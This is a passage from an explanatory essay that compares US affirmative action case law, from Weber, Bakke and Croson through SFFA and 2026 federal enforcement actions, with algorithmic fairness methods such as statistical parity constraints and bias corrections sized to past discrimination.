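Employers can also adopt a plan without being ordered to. In 1974 Kaiser Aluminum and the steelworkers' union agreed on one for a plant in Gramercy, Louisiana. Fewer than 2 percent of the plant's skilled craft workers were Black, while the area's workforce was 39 percent Black. Kaiser had been hiring experienced craft workers, and craft unions had long excluded Black people. Under the plan, Kaiser trained its own production workers for craft jobs and gave half of the training places to Black employees. Brian Weber,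 a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued.

Opponents of affirmative action relied on a provision stating that Title VII does not require employers to give preferential treatment, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules on Affirmative Action Programs*. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court cited the same provision in concluding that Title VII allows employers to give some preferences voluntarily. The majority reasoned that Congress could have written "require or permit" but wrote only "require."

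The Court approved Kaiser's plan because it met several conditions, which two law firms' articles, Constangy's *Feds sue Minnesota for discrimination in hiring* and Butzel's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Affirmative Action Guidance*, still give as the test. There must be an obvious imbalance in a traditionally segregated kind of job. The plan must not needlessly "trammel" other workers' interests, for example by barring them from advancement. Kaiser dismissed nobody, and white workers got half of the training places. The plan must also be temporary, and Kaiser's was to end when the Black share of craft workers matched that of the local workforce.

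That target looks a lot like statistical parity. But Kaiser could use it only to correct an imbalance, not to maintain the proportions afterward. Dwork and colleagues' guarantee, by contrast, applies to every set of decisions for as long as the system runs.

*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended *Weber* to public employers and to sex. Santa Clara County's transportation agency had no women among its 238 skilled craft workers, and its plan let managers count sex as one factor. From seven qualified candidates for road dispatcher, the agency promoted Diane Joyce, who had an interview score of 73, over Paul Johnson, who had 75. The Court upheld the decision. It did not require the agency to prove that it had discriminated against women in the past, and it put the burden of proving a plan invalid on the person challenging it. The plan had no end date, but the Court accepted this because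 the agency was moving gradually and had not reserved a specific number of jobs.

Johnson had not raised a constitutional claim, so the Court judged the plan only under Title VII. A public employer must also satisfy equal protection, which is a harder test when a plan uses race. The government needs strong evidence that its plan remedies unlawful discrimination, and an imbalance in a traditionally segregated job is not enough. The Court applied this standard to city contracts in *Croson* (1989). In 1986, it had struck down a Michigan school board's policy of protecting minority teachers from layoffs. In July 2026, a federal judge ruled against Houston's race-conscious contracting program under the Fourteenth Amendment (Law360, *Houston's Race-Conscious Contracting Program Struck Down*).

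A private factory may therefore adopt a race-conscious affirmative action plan that a city could not. The exception is narrow even for private employers, and lawyers at Butzel think few modern workplaces meet its conditions.

### Admissions cases from *Bakke* to *Fisher*

University admissions followed a separate line of cases, in which the mechanism mattered a great deal.

| Case | How the school used race | Result |
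|---|---|---|
| *Bakke* (1978) | The medical school at Davis reserved 16 of 100 places for minority applicants | Struck down |
| *Gratz* (2003) | Michigan's undergraduate college added 20 points for under-represented minority applicants | Struck down |
| *Grutter* (2003) | Michigan's law school treated race as one factor in reading each applicant's whole file | Upheld |
| *Fisher* (2013, 2016) | Texas filled most places by class rank and considered race in a personal score for the rest | Upheld in 2016 |
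| *SFFA* (2023) | Harvard and North Carolina treated race as one factor in individual review | Struck down |

In *Bakke*, four justices would have upheld the Davis program and four would have struck it down under Title VI, so Justice Lewis Powell's opinion decided the case. The program let minority applicants compete for all 100 places but white applicants for only 84. Powell rejected this arrangement and said seeking a set percentage of a racial group for its own sake was discrimination. But he accepted the educational benefits of a diverse student body as a compelling interest. He wrote that a school could count race as a "plus" in an individual's file, and he cited Harvard's system as a model.

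Michigan's undergraduate college guaranteed admission to applicants with 100 points out of 150. It automatically gave minority applicants 20 points for race, but gave at most 5 points for artistic talent, however exceptional. The Court objected that the race bonus decided the outcome for nearly every minority applicant who met the minimum qualifications. The college also gave 20 points to athletes and to socioeconomically disadvantaged students, but those bonuses did not raise the same problem.

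Michigan's law school wanted a "critical mass" of minority students, enough that they would not feel isolated. Instead of adding a fixed bonus, its staff could give race more weight in one application than in another. The Court upheld this by five votes to four and said it expected such preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years.

In dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed to the school's own numbers. Black people made up 9.7 percent of applicants and 9.4 percent of admitted students in 1995, and 7.5 and 7.3 percent in 2000. These figures are close to statistical parity, which a developer would count as a success, but Rehnquist took them as evidence of racial balancing.

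The University of Texas admitted most of its students automatically if they ranked near the top of their high school class. For the remaining places, it combined grades and test scores with a personal score, in which race was one of many elements. In 2013 the Supreme Court sent *Fisher* back to the lower court for a stricter review, in which judges had to check for themselves that no workable race-neutral alternative would achieve the same diversity. In 2016 the Supreme Court upheld the program by four votes to three.

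### *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*

Students for Fair Admissions, a group founded by the activist Edward Blum, sued Harvard and the University of North Carolina. At Harvard, race could influence the first reader's overall score and the later committee discussions. In a final step called the "lop," the committee shortened the list of provisionally admitted students. The list showed four facts about each student: race, eligibility for financial aid, whether the student was a recruited athlete, and whether the student was an alumnus's child.

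Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion found both universities' systems unlawful, for four reasons.

**Unmeasurable goals.** The universities' goals included training future leaders and exposing students to different views. Roberts called these goals commendable but said no court could tell when a university had reached them, or how far short it would fall without using race. He also thought the racial categories were too crude to serve these goals. "Asian," for example, covers people with origins in both China and India.

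Favoring some applicants because of their race disadvantages others, because a class has a limited number of places. A lower court had found that Harvard's use of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1 percent.

**Stereotyping.** In Roberts's view, a university that gives credit for race alone assumes that people of the same race think alike.

Neither Harvard nor the University of North Carolina could say when it would stop considering race in admissions. Both suggested they would stop once minority groups had meaningful representation, but Chief Justice Roberts replied that checking this meant comparing the racial makeup of the class with some proportion, which is racial balancing.

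Universities have difficulty answering both the objection to unmeasurable goals and the objection to racial balancing. A goal such as better leadership is hard to measure. A university could adopt statistical parity as a measurable goal instead, but it would then be aiming at a racial proportion.

Feingold (2023) nevertheless argues in *Affirmative Action After SFFA* that the decision is narrower than the headlines suggested, because Roberts ruled on two admissions systems and did not formally overturn *Grutter*. Justice Clarence Thomas, however, wrote separately that *Grutter* was overruled "for all intents and purposes." Feingold sets out several defenses a university could still try. It could state its diversity goals in more quantifiable terms, though this runs into the problem above. It could also argue that it is remedying specific unlawful discrimination of its own, which Roberts recognized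 as a compelling interest. North Carolina expressly declined to make this argument, although it kept Black students out until federal courts stopped it in 1955 and resisted integration for decades afterward.

The opinion also did not address military academies, which might have distinct interests in diversity, but the academies stopped considering race in 2025. Feingold suggests that medical schools might also have distinct interests, and cites research in which Black patients had better results with Black doctors. He admits that perhaps no facts would persuade the present Court, and university lawyers seem safer assuming that none would.

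Applicants may still write about race, and a university can consider an essay on how race affected an applicant's life if the discussion is tied to that person's character or ability. For example, an admissions officer may credit the determination a student showed in dealing with discrimination, but not the student's race. Roberts warned universities not to use essays to restore the system the Court had just struck down.

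Feingold also thinks the decision strengthened the case for criteria that ignore race, even when a school adopts them to increase diversity. Thomas Jefferson, a selective public high school in Virginia, began relying less on standardized tests, dropped its application fee and ensured places for students from each feeder school. A federal appeals court upheld the changes, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

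### Federal enforcement against universities

The Justice Department now takes a much broader view of what *SFFA* forbids. In September 2026, it and the Education Department announced a finding that the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, had discriminated against white and Asian applicants.

Part of the evidence was an application prompt that asked how applicants' perspective and experience would contribute to diversity, and listed race among the possible topics along with socioeconomic background, geography and ideology, according to La Nación's *Trump administration claims UC Berkeley law school discriminates against white, Asian applicants*. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, called the essays a "backdoor" for finding out applicants' race. The law school's dean, Erwin Chemerinsky, replied that the school gives no preference based on race.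 California has banned such preferences at public universities since the 1990s.

The rest of the evidence was statistical. Among students admitted in 2025, the median Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score was 167 for Black students, 170 for Hispanic students and 172 for white and Asian students. This gap is weak evidence on its own, because a school that admitted everyone above a single cutoff, without knowing anyone's race, would still see different medians if one group had more applicants far above the cutoff.

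The department also compared applicants with similar test scores and grades, which is better evidence. It estimated that Black applicants' odds of admission in 2025 were 5.8 times those of the comparison group, according to Northwest Asian Weekly's *DOJ accuses UC Berkeley Law of discriminating against Asian, white applicants* (2026). If an applicant from the comparison group had a 10 percent chance of admission, a similar Black applicant would have a chance of about 39 percent. Essays, recommendations and work experience could account for some of that difference, and *SFFA* allows credit for some essays about race. But these factors would have to favor Black applicants strongly to account for all of it.

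In October the Justice Department (2026) made a similar finding against the law school at the University of California, Los Angeles. It said the school had rejected white and Asian applicants with the same LSAT scores as Black and Hispanic applicants it admitted, and concluded that the rejected applicants would "plainly" have been admitted if they had been Black or Hispanic. That does not follow, since any school that looks beyond test scores will reject some applicants with the same scores as others it admits. The department also gave stronger evidence: in 2024 and 2025 combined, half of the admitted Black students scored no higher than the bottom tenth or so of admitted white students.

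The Justice Department has also targeted the medical school at Davis, which lost *Bakke*. The department objected to a scale that ranked applicants by disadvantage, using facts such as family income and parental education, because it believes the school chose those facts as proxies for race. The school denies discriminating, according to TaxProf Blog's *Justice Department Finds University of California Davis Medical School Discriminates* (2026). If the department is right about the law, a university's reason for adopting a race-neutral criterion can make that criterion unlawful, and Feingold's advice would be much riskier to follow.

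These findings are accusations by an enforcement agency, not court rulings. The department says it will negotiate with the schools and sue if they do not agree to change. So far the government has had trouble getting the data through the courts. In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts widened an order blocking the Education Department's demand for admissions records, according to the teachers' union NEA (2026). In November another judge dismissed the Justice Department's suit for Harvard's records because the department had skipped required steps before suing, according to *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle* (Rahman, 2026). The department can file again, and the judge did not decide whether Harvard had discriminated.

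### The challenge to *Weber* and *Johnson*

*SFFA* did not decide what employers may do under Title VII, but the Supreme Court has since made it easier for some workers to sue. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that Ohio's youth services department had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her in favor of gay colleagues. Some appeals courts required majority-group plaintiffs like Ames to produce extra evidence of "background circumstances," showing that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. In June 2025 the Court unanimously rejected this rule. America First Legal, an advocacy group that had filed a brief in the case, summarized the holding in *MAJOR VICTORY — U.S. Supreme Court Strikes Down Discriminatory Rule* as meaning that Title VII protects everyone equally.

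*Ames* did not involve an affirmative action plan and did not change the rules from *Weber* and *Johnson*. A white or male worker who challenges such a plan no longer faces the extra requirement but must still prove the plan invalid.

Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on the EEOC's written guidance. Employers with voluntary plans lost this defense when the agency withdrew its guidelines in June 2026, as Littler's *EEOC Rescinds Guidance Permissible Affirmative Action* points out. In 2024 the agency's current chair called the doctrine from the two cases an "extremely narrow exception," according to Venable's *Department of Justice Is Expanding Its Definition* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (June 8, 2026)* says the EEOC's latest enforcement plan suggests that the agency will try to get the cases reversed.

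No court appears to have overruled or narrowed either decision by late 2026, and National Law Review describes both as binding. Lower courts have refused to extend them. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled against a New Jersey school board that had laid off a white teacher instead of an equally senior Black colleague to keep its business department diverse. The board could not rely on *Weber* because there was no imbalance to correct. In 2024 another appeals court blocked a venture fund's grant contest for businesses owned by Black women. The contest excluded everyone else, which *Weber* does not allow.

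The most direct threat is the Justice Department's suit against Minnesota, filed in January 2026. The department argues that *Weber* put the "spirit" of Title VII above its text, and that the Court has since held, in a 2020 case on gay and transgender workers, that clear text must prevail. Under that case, an employer discriminates if changing a worker's race or sex would have changed its decision, so a preference that changes any decision fails the test, whatever its purpose.

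The department adds that Minnesota would lose even under *Weber* and *Johnson*, because the state relies on a gap between its workforce and the labor market without identifying past discrimination. This argument is weaker, because Santa Clara County did not have to prove its own past discrimination either. The department cites a 2009 appeals court decision that requires a "narrowly tailored" remedy for past discrimination, a standard closer to the constitutional test than to the one in *Johnson*. Minnesota may be more vulnerable because its rules cover every agency, while *Weber* concerned traditionally segregated jobs.

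On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department asked to rewrite its complaint to challenge only the rules as written, not how agencies had applied them. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ retreats by walking back affirmative action hiring lawsuit* (2026) calls this a retreat, but the department would still ask the court to declare the policy illegal and permanently block it. The change could speed up the case by removing most factual disputes.

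Dorsey's *DOJ Sues MN Over Affirmative Action* argues that the federal government can win only if *Weber* is overturned, most likely in the Supreme Court. The case is before a special panel of three judges, and Crowell's *Federal Government Challenges Minnesota Law Requiring Affirmative Action in State Government* notes that the losing side can appeal directly to the Supreme Court.

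## How large the adjustment may be

Fair affirmative action sets the size of an adjustment in advance. If two groups receive an outcome at different rates, the algorithm closes the gap to within the tolerance ε, whatever caused it. A US government body that wants to prefer members of a racial group must first identify the discrimination it is remedying, and the preference can be no larger than the remedy needs. Measuring the remedy requires choosing a comparison pool, and that choice can determine whether a hiring record looks like severe exclusion or ordinary chance.

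### Richmond's 30 percent

The main case on both points is the Supreme Court's *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989). In 1983 Richmond, Virginia, began requiring its prime contractors, the construction companies it hired directly, to subcontract at least 30 percent of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. Half of the city's residents were Black, but minority-owned firms had won only 0.67 percent of its prime contracts over five years. Local contractors' associations had almost no minority members. One city council member, a lawyer in Richmond since 1961, said that racial exclusion was widespread in the industry. Nobody presented direct evidence that the city or its prime contractors had discriminated.

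That autumn the J. A. Croson Company submitted the only bid, $126,530, for a plumbing job at the city jail. The fixtures made up 75 percent of the price, so Croson could meet the 30 percent requirement only by buying them from a minority-owned supplier. The one supplier that showed interest had trouble getting credit approval, and its eventual quote would have added $7,663.16 to the cost. Croson sued after the city refused to waive the requirement or raise the price and decided to seek new bids.

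A federal appeals court at first upheld the 30 percent figure as reasonable for a city whose population was 50 percent minority. It reasoned that a set-aside had to be well above 0.67 percent to draw new minority firms into the industry. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and the appeals court reversed itself. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled against the city, six to three.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote the main opinion, objected to the comparison with the city's population because building work takes special qualifications. She said the city should have compared minority firms' share of the qualified firms in the local market with their share of the city's construction spending, but the city knew neither number. The record suggested that minority firms' overall participation in city contracts was 7 to 8 percent, and a contractors' representative had told the council that minorities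 owned 4.7 percent of construction firms nationwide. If Richmond's market resembled the country's, which nobody established, there may have been no shortfall.

O'Connor also called it "completely unrealistic" to assume that minorities would enter a trade in "lockstep proportion" to their share of the population. She thought the 30 percent figure fit no goal except perhaps "outright racial balancing." She wrote that it was "sheer speculation" how many minority firms Richmond would have had without past societal discrimination, and that a remedy for such a vague wrong could continue until minority firms' share of contracts matched the minority share of the population. The target of statistical parity is this same end point, which O'Connor treated as a sign that the remedy had no proper limit.

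The plan's list of beneficiaries counted against it too. The list included Aleut-owned firms from anywhere in the country, although the city had no evidence of discrimination against Aleuts in Richmond's construction industry. The council also had not considered helping small firms of every race with financing, or with the bonds that guarantee a contractor will finish a job.

The Court allowed preferences in limited circumstances. If the city hired far fewer qualified minority contractors than were willing and able to do the work, a court could infer exclusion. The city could then act against the firms responsible and, "in the extreme case," use a narrowly tailored racial preference. O'Connor and two other justices added that a city could act even if it had not discriminated itself, as long as its spending had made it a "passive participant" in discrimination by private firms.

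Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought Richmond's history of segregated schools and Congress's findings about the construction industry were enough evidence. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the city should lose, but did not think remedying past wrongs was the only acceptable reason to consider race. He also pointed out that the plan would mostly help minority firms that had survived discrimination, because firms destroyed by it could not bid. Dwork and colleagues' procedure has a similar weakness as a remedy, because it raises the chances of members of S whether or not anyone wronged them.

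In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), the Court extended strict scrutiny to the federal government's racial preferences. In 1980, it had upheld a 10 percent federal set-aside, largely out of deference to Congress. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) argues that lower courts have since read too much into *Adarand*. In the paper's account, the Court adopted strict scrutiny to tell which racial classifications are benign, and did not deny that some are.

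### Three baselines for one hiring record

Suppose a city hires 100 electricians, 10 of them from group S. The group makes up 40 percent of the city's residents, 25 percent of the applicants and 15 percent of the area's licensed electricians.

| Baseline | Share from S | Hires expected from S | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| City population | 40% | 40 | 30 |
| Applicants | 25% | 25 | 15 |
| Licensed electricians in the area | 15% | 15 | 5 |

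The choice of baseline also affects whether there is any evidence of discrimination. An employer that drew 100 people at random from a pool that was 15 percent S would get 10 or fewer from S about one time in ten. If the pool were 25 percent S, that would happen less than once in a thousand times.

Courts choose the baseline according to the job. For work that needs little training, comparison with the general population can be fair evidence. For skilled work, according to Justia's summary of *Johnson*, the comparison should be with people in the area's labor force who have the relevant qualifications. The plan in *Weber* could use the whole local workforce as its baseline because Kaiser was choosing trainees, who did not need to have the skills already.

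The size of the adjustment also depends on the geographic area used for comparison. In a job discrimination case that the Department of Justice (1986) summarized in a court filing, Black people made up 22.8 percent of the city's population, 11.8 percent of the county's and 10.2 percent of the metropolitan area's. A workforce that was 12 percent Black would have been far below the city's figure but above the other two.

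Each baseline can mislead. An employer with a reputation for discrimination may get few applications from S, which makes its hiring look good when compared with its applicant pool. An employer that advertises widely in S's neighborhoods may attract many unlicensed applicants and look worse by the same comparison. Using the licensed pool avoids both problems but doesn't account for any trouble members of S had getting into the apprenticeships they needed for a license.

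Policy can also change the qualified pool. Rosa (2026), in *After Affirmative Action Ends, Minority- and Women-Owned Contractors Face an Uphill Battle*, found that when US states banned affirmative action, businesses run by minorities and women became smaller than other contractors and were less likely to enter the market, though no more likely to close. A state that measured its shortfall some years after a ban would therefore be using a pool that the ban had helped to shrink. This finding supports the first appeals court's point in *Croson* that a remedy tied to the existing firms may never produce new ones, but it does not show how many firms there should be.

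Dwork and colleagues write of the "underlying population," which in practice means whoever is in the developer's data. If the data cover all applicants, parity in the example requires 25 hires from S. If the developer first removes unlicensed applicants, and licensed applicants resemble the area's licensed electricians, parity requires 15. The second version is close to equalized opportunity, which *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (Ramnarayan, 2018) describes as giving qualified people in every group the same chance of a good outcome. A developer can therefore adopt the baseline that courts prefer. But a court would treat a gap of five as a reason to look for discrimination, while a parity constraint would remove the gap whatever its cause.

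### Goals and quotas under Title VII

Under section 703(j), Title VII does not require an employer or union to prefer any group because the group's share of the workforce differs from its share of a community or of the available workers. The city in the example therefore does not violate Title VII merely by having 10 electricians from S instead of 40, or even instead of 15. The Court held in *Weber*, however, that employers may adopt some preferences voluntarily.

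The justices later disagreed about whether the section also limits what a judge can order after finding discrimination. A federal court had ordered Local 28, a New York sheet metal workers' union with a long record of discrimination, to reach 29.23 percent nonwhite membership by August 1987 or face ruinous fines. The Supreme Court upheld the order 5–4 in 1986. O'Connor (1986), in *Local 28 of the Sheet Metal Workers' International Association v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, wrote separately that this "goal" was a quota. The union had about 3,100 members, 15.5 percent of them nonwhite. Even if it admitted one nonwhite apprentice for every white one, it would have needed about 2,050 new members to reach the target, and demand for its work had fallen sharply.

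O'Connor distinguished quotas from permissible goals by how strictly they bind an employer or union. A quota must be met regardless of economic conditions or how many qualified people apply, while a permissible goal requires only a good faith effort "to come within a range demarcated by the goal itself." She took much of this distinction from a 1973 memorandum by the EEOC and the Justice and Labor Departments. The agencies defined a quota as a fixed number or percentage that an employer must reach or may not exceed, regardless of the number of qualified applicants.

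The Labor Department's rules for federal contractors used the same distinction. The rules, *Affirmative Action Programs* (2000), were still in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, in June 2026, although the department had stopped enforcing them. A contractor first estimated "availability," the percentage of women or minorities among the qualified people it could recruit, promote or train. For a group of jobs, it averaged these percentages, weighted by the share of workers in each job. If 60 percent of the group's workers held a job with 10 percent availability and 40 percent held one with 20 percent, the group's availability was 14 percent. A contractor that employed fewer women or minorities than expected from this figure had to set a yearly placement goal at least equal to availability, but setting a goal was not an admission of discrimination.

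The goal was supposed to make contractors look harder for candidates without changing how they chose among them. According to the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (2009), which enforced the rules, a goal was neither a ceiling nor a floor and created no set-asides. The Department of Labor (1996) recalled that its officials had expected from the start that some people would mistake goals for quotas. The worry was reasonable, since the easiest way for a manager under pressure to reach 14 percent is to prefer members of the group. The surviving goal, for workers with disabilities, uses the same language about quotas (eCFR, *Utilization goals*).

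### Whether a parity constraint is a quota

The tolerance ε looks like the "range" that O'Connor had in mind. The college in the earlier example has 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from S, and 200 places. Exact parity gives S 20 places. With ε = 0.05, the expected number of places for S can be between 15.5 and 24.5.

Even so, the constraint behaves like a quota. The optimizer rejects every admissions rule outside that range, regardless of good faith or how few members of S are qualified. A larger ε widens the range, and a large enough ε stops the constraint from affecting the result, but whenever the constraint does affect the result, it does so by ruling out proportions.

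A defender could distinguish parity from the 16 reserved places in *Bakke*, because the college reserves no particular seats and the number it admits from S rises and falls with S's applications. But the order against Local 28 also set a percentage, and the 1973 definition covers percentages as well as numbers.

Developers can use the same formula as a goal. They could train a model without the constraint, measure the gap in rates, and, whenever it exceeds ε, look for a cause such as an unnecessary job requirement or a poor source of applicants. Contractors did something similar with availability figures. A softer version of the constraint, which penalizes gaps during training without forbidding them, is harder to classify. It imposes no fixed percentage, so it is not a quota in the 1973 sense. But if it gives members of S an advantage over equally qualified members of T, it is a preference,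 and a placement goal did not justify preferences either.

### Sizing the correction to past discrimination

Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Xiang looked for a legal basis on which a government agency could build a numerical racial adjustment into an algorithm. The admissions cases did not provide one. In 2020 they still let schools weigh race flexibly, but any weight an algorithm gives to race is a number. Ho and Xiang compare common fairness methods, such as separate loan cutoffs for each group, with the 20 points that the Supreme Court barred Michigan from awarding to minority applicants in *Gratz*.

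Ho and Xiang therefore propose relying on the contracting cases. After *Croson*, governments commissioned "disparity studies," which compare minority firms' share of the qualified firms in a market with their share of government contracts. Many studies add statistical tests for other explanations, such as firm size, and testimony about discrimination. With a strong enough study, a government could set percentage targets or let a minority firm win with a slightly higher bid. Ho and Xiang note that when a federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department program of this kind, it faulted the evidence and did not forbid price adjustments in general.

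Under the proposal, a developer should set the correction equal to the effect of the institution's own past discrimination. The fairness literature usually leaves the size of the correction to the developer's discretion. In the electricians example, matching the city's population adds 30 hires from S, while a correction based on the licensed pool adds at most 5. A court might reject even that smaller correction, since chance could explain the gap.

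Ho and Xiang apply the idea to *Gratz*, suggesting that the 20-point bonus might have been justified if Michigan had found that its past practices, such as favoring alumni's children, put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points. The example has three weaknesses. If favoring alumni's children causes the harm, the university can stop doing it, and *Croson* requires a government to consider such race-neutral remedies first. A preference for alumni's children may also be lawful, in which case there is no legal wrong to remedy. Finally, an average disadvantage of 20 points does not mean that each minority applicant lost 20.

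Ho and Xiang's other example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed separate tools for predicting reoffending by men and by women, because women reoffend less often in the data. Ho and Xiang note that courts may have been more lenient toward women, which would lower women's recorded rate. If so, separate tools would preserve that leniency, while a single tool might correct it. The right adjustment depends on how much of the difference in recorded rates comes from the courts' leniency.

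In *Big Data Affirmative Action*, Salib (2022) proposed automating this kind of correction. Algorithms would use large datasets to estimate how much harm discrimination had done to members of a group, then adjust human decisions by that amount and no more. The system would shorten Black defendants' sentences if judges gave them longer ones than comparable white defendants, and raise women's pay if an employer underpaid them. Salib argued that the Supreme Court had objected only to plans that lacked evidence or went beyond the discrimination they were meant to cure, not to affirmative action as such.

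### A trial on Oregon sentences

Girvan's *Post Hoc Interventions in Criminal Sentencing* tried a correction much like Salib's on real records, without changing anyone's sentence. Oregon's guidelines set a presumptive sentence based on the severity of the offense and the offender's criminal history. Using 168,290 sentences from 2004 to 2014, and accounting for the legally relevant factors and sex, Girvan estimated that the odds of prison instead of jail or probation were 2.06 times as high for people whom officials had recorded as Hispanic as for white people.

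A comparison with a third group makes discrimination a more convincing explanation. Officials had recorded some people as white who would probably call themselves Hispanic, according to a statistical estimate. These people had about the same odds of prison as others recorded as white. If an unmeasured difference between Hispanic and white offenders explained the gap, the gap should have appeared in this group too, unless the misrecorded people were unusual in other ways.

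Girvan then subtracted the estimated effect from the model's predictions for later cases. For offenders recorded as Hispanic, judges had imposed 1,947 prison sentences. The model predicted 2,192 without the correction and 1,695 with it. The correction changed about 5 to 10 percent of this group's sentences, depending on whether one starts from the actual number or the uncorrected prediction.

The method assumes that bias stays constant over time, but the uncorrected model predicted 2,192 prison sentences and judges imposed only 1,947. One possible explanation is that the disparity shrank after 2014, in which case a correction based on older cases would be too large. Girvan also lists the condition that the "cure" must not be worse than the disease. If the original difference had a legitimate cause, the correction would itself be discrimination.

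### Whether data can isolate an institution's share

The Oregon study comes close to making the separation that the law demands. The state had specified in advance what should determine a sentence, so a remaining difference by perceived ethnicity points to the sentencing stage. The model doesn't correct for anything earlier, so if heavier policing gave Hispanic people longer criminal records, it uses those records unadjusted. A remedy based on the model would therefore leave out what *Bakke* called "societal discrimination."

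The estimate can still be too high or too low. A legitimate factor missing from the records would make discrimination look larger than it was. If part of a person's criminal history reflects earlier biased decisions by the same courts, controlling for that history would hide some of the courts' own discrimination. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warn that there is often no obvious way to remove the effects of past discrimination from historical data. An average effect also cannot show which defendants a judge treated unfairly, so Salib's system would shorten some sentences that were already fair.

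Richmond's problem was much harder. To size its remedy by population, the city would have needed to know how many minority-owned construction firms would exist if unions, banks and schools had never discriminated. No dataset contains that number, and a more accurate model of the world as it is would not provide it. An institution can sometimes use data to isolate the effect of one stage of decisions that it controls and records well, but not the effect of generations of exclusion by many institutions.

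Ho and Xiang accept that their approach would therefore leave much discrimination uncorrected. An agency that trains a hiring model on a technology company's records might copy the company's bias but struggle to show that it was responsible for that bias, though the "passive participant" idea might help. An agency with no history of discrimination might also be unable to correct a bias that its developers had predicted before using the model. *Race-Aware Algorithms* makes a more basic objection, that Ho and Xiang assume that taking race into account to remove a model's bias is discrimination that needs a defense.

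### After *SFFA*

*SFFA* strengthened Ho and Xiang's argument in one respect, because it left remedying specific past discrimination as a possible justification after diversity no longer worked as one. The Court also complained that the universities lacked "sufficiently focused and measurable objectives," as quoted in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*. A correction based on a measured harm is less open to that complaint because it has a definite size and should end when the harm does.

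The Court's objection to using race "in a negative manner" is harder to meet. If a city gives five more jobs to members of S, five other people do not get them. Sentencing is different, because shortening one defendant's sentence does not lengthen anyone else's. But a white defendant with the same record could complain of serving a longer sentence, and the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

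Ho and Xiang warned that the contracting cases might not remain a safe basis, and contracting programs have since suffered legal setbacks. In 2023, a white couple who own landscaping businesses filed the suit that led to the July 2026 ruling against Houston (Zuvanich, 2026, *Houston's decades-old program awarding city contracts to minority-owned businesses is ruled unconstitutional*). The judge struck down the provisions on minority-owned businesses in a program that had run for more than 40 years, and the city was considering an appeal (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *Federal judge says Houston can't consider race when awarding contracts*). *Croson* still allows a remedial preference in principle, but a developer relying on Salib's 2022 view that such corrections are legal would be taking a considerable risk.

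### When past injustice shaped the base rates

A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome a model predicts, such as repaying a loan. Suppose 60 of 100 people in T would repay and 40 of 100 in S would. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly but had to approve half of each group would lend to 10 people in S who would default and refuse 10 in T who would repay. Ramnarayan describes this as the main drawback of parity, because parity rules out even a perfectly accurate model whenever base rates differ.

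But Ramnarayan also argues that where historical mistreatment explains a difference in base rates between groups, current rates may be a poor guide and parity may be fairer. *The racist algorithm?* similarly recommends designing race- and gender-conscious algorithms to account for discrimination already in the data.

The argument for equal selection rates is strongest when injustice has distorted the measurement. If a test understates what members of S can do, selecting at equal rates may identify more capable people than selecting by score. The argument is weaker when injustice has changed the outcome being predicted. Someone whom employers excluded from good jobs may really be less able to repay a loan, and defaulting can leave that person worse off. Equal rates could still be justified in that case as a way of sharing opportunities, but not as a more accurate judgment of who will repay.

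Supporters of parity can also use O'Connor's point about speculation in their favor. If nobody knows how many minority firms Richmond would have had without discrimination, then nobody knows whether the existing number is right. Making no correction assumes it is, but equal shares may be the more reasonable guess when the history of exclusion is severe. This is a serious moral argument, but it fails in US courts because strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the government that classifies by race, so uncertainty counts against the preference.

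Ramnarayan would not impose parity without knowing why the base rates differ. His method treats wrongly refusing a loan to a poor applicant as a worse error than wrongly refusing one to a rich applicant, because the poor applicant loses more. The lender adjusts for income, so it does not need to know anyone's race or estimate how much of anyone's poverty came from discrimination. Groups with lower incomes benefit most, but the result need not be parity.

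## Who counts as similar

Two admissions rules can give a group the same number of places and still admit different people from it. Which applicants a rule treats as alike determines who gains a place and who loses one. Dwork and colleagues use a similarity metric to define in advance which applicants are alike. US law has two similar-sounding ideas, but lawyers argue over them case by case.

Under the first idea, a government must treat "similarly situated" people alike. The Supreme Court has described equal protection in roughly those words, and the phrase also appears in employment cases. A worker who alleges disparate treatment often points to a colleague of another race or sex who fared better. The two sides then dispute whether the colleague is a fair comparison, based on facts such as whether both had the same job, supervisor and disciplinary record. Judges weigh the facts that the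 parties raise. They do not measure similarity numerically, and their decision about one comparison does not determine how the employer must treat the rest of its staff.

The second idea, individual consideration, comes from the admissions cases, which required schools that considered race to read each applicant's file as a whole. It does not call for comparing applicants in pairs.

A metric has to cover every possible pair of people, so whoever writes it must decide beforehand how far a strong work record makes up for a weak exam result. Dwork and colleagues point out that many institutions already use something like a metric, such as credit scores or an index that combines grades and test results. Some institutions adjust these measures by group to increase geographic or ethnic diversity.

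### Matching by rank

Dwork and colleagues' procedure maps group S onto group T in the way that moves people the smallest average distance. Suppose the only information is one test score, and distance is the difference between two people's scores. S has two members, who scored 50 and 70, and T has two, who scored 60 and 80. Matching 50 with 60 and 70 with 80 gives an average distance of 10. Matching 50 with 80 and 70 with 60 gives an average of 20, so the procedure uses the first matching.

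The same holds for any scores. If a ≤ b in S and c ≤ d in T, then

|a − c| + |b − d| ≤ |a − d| + |b − c|.

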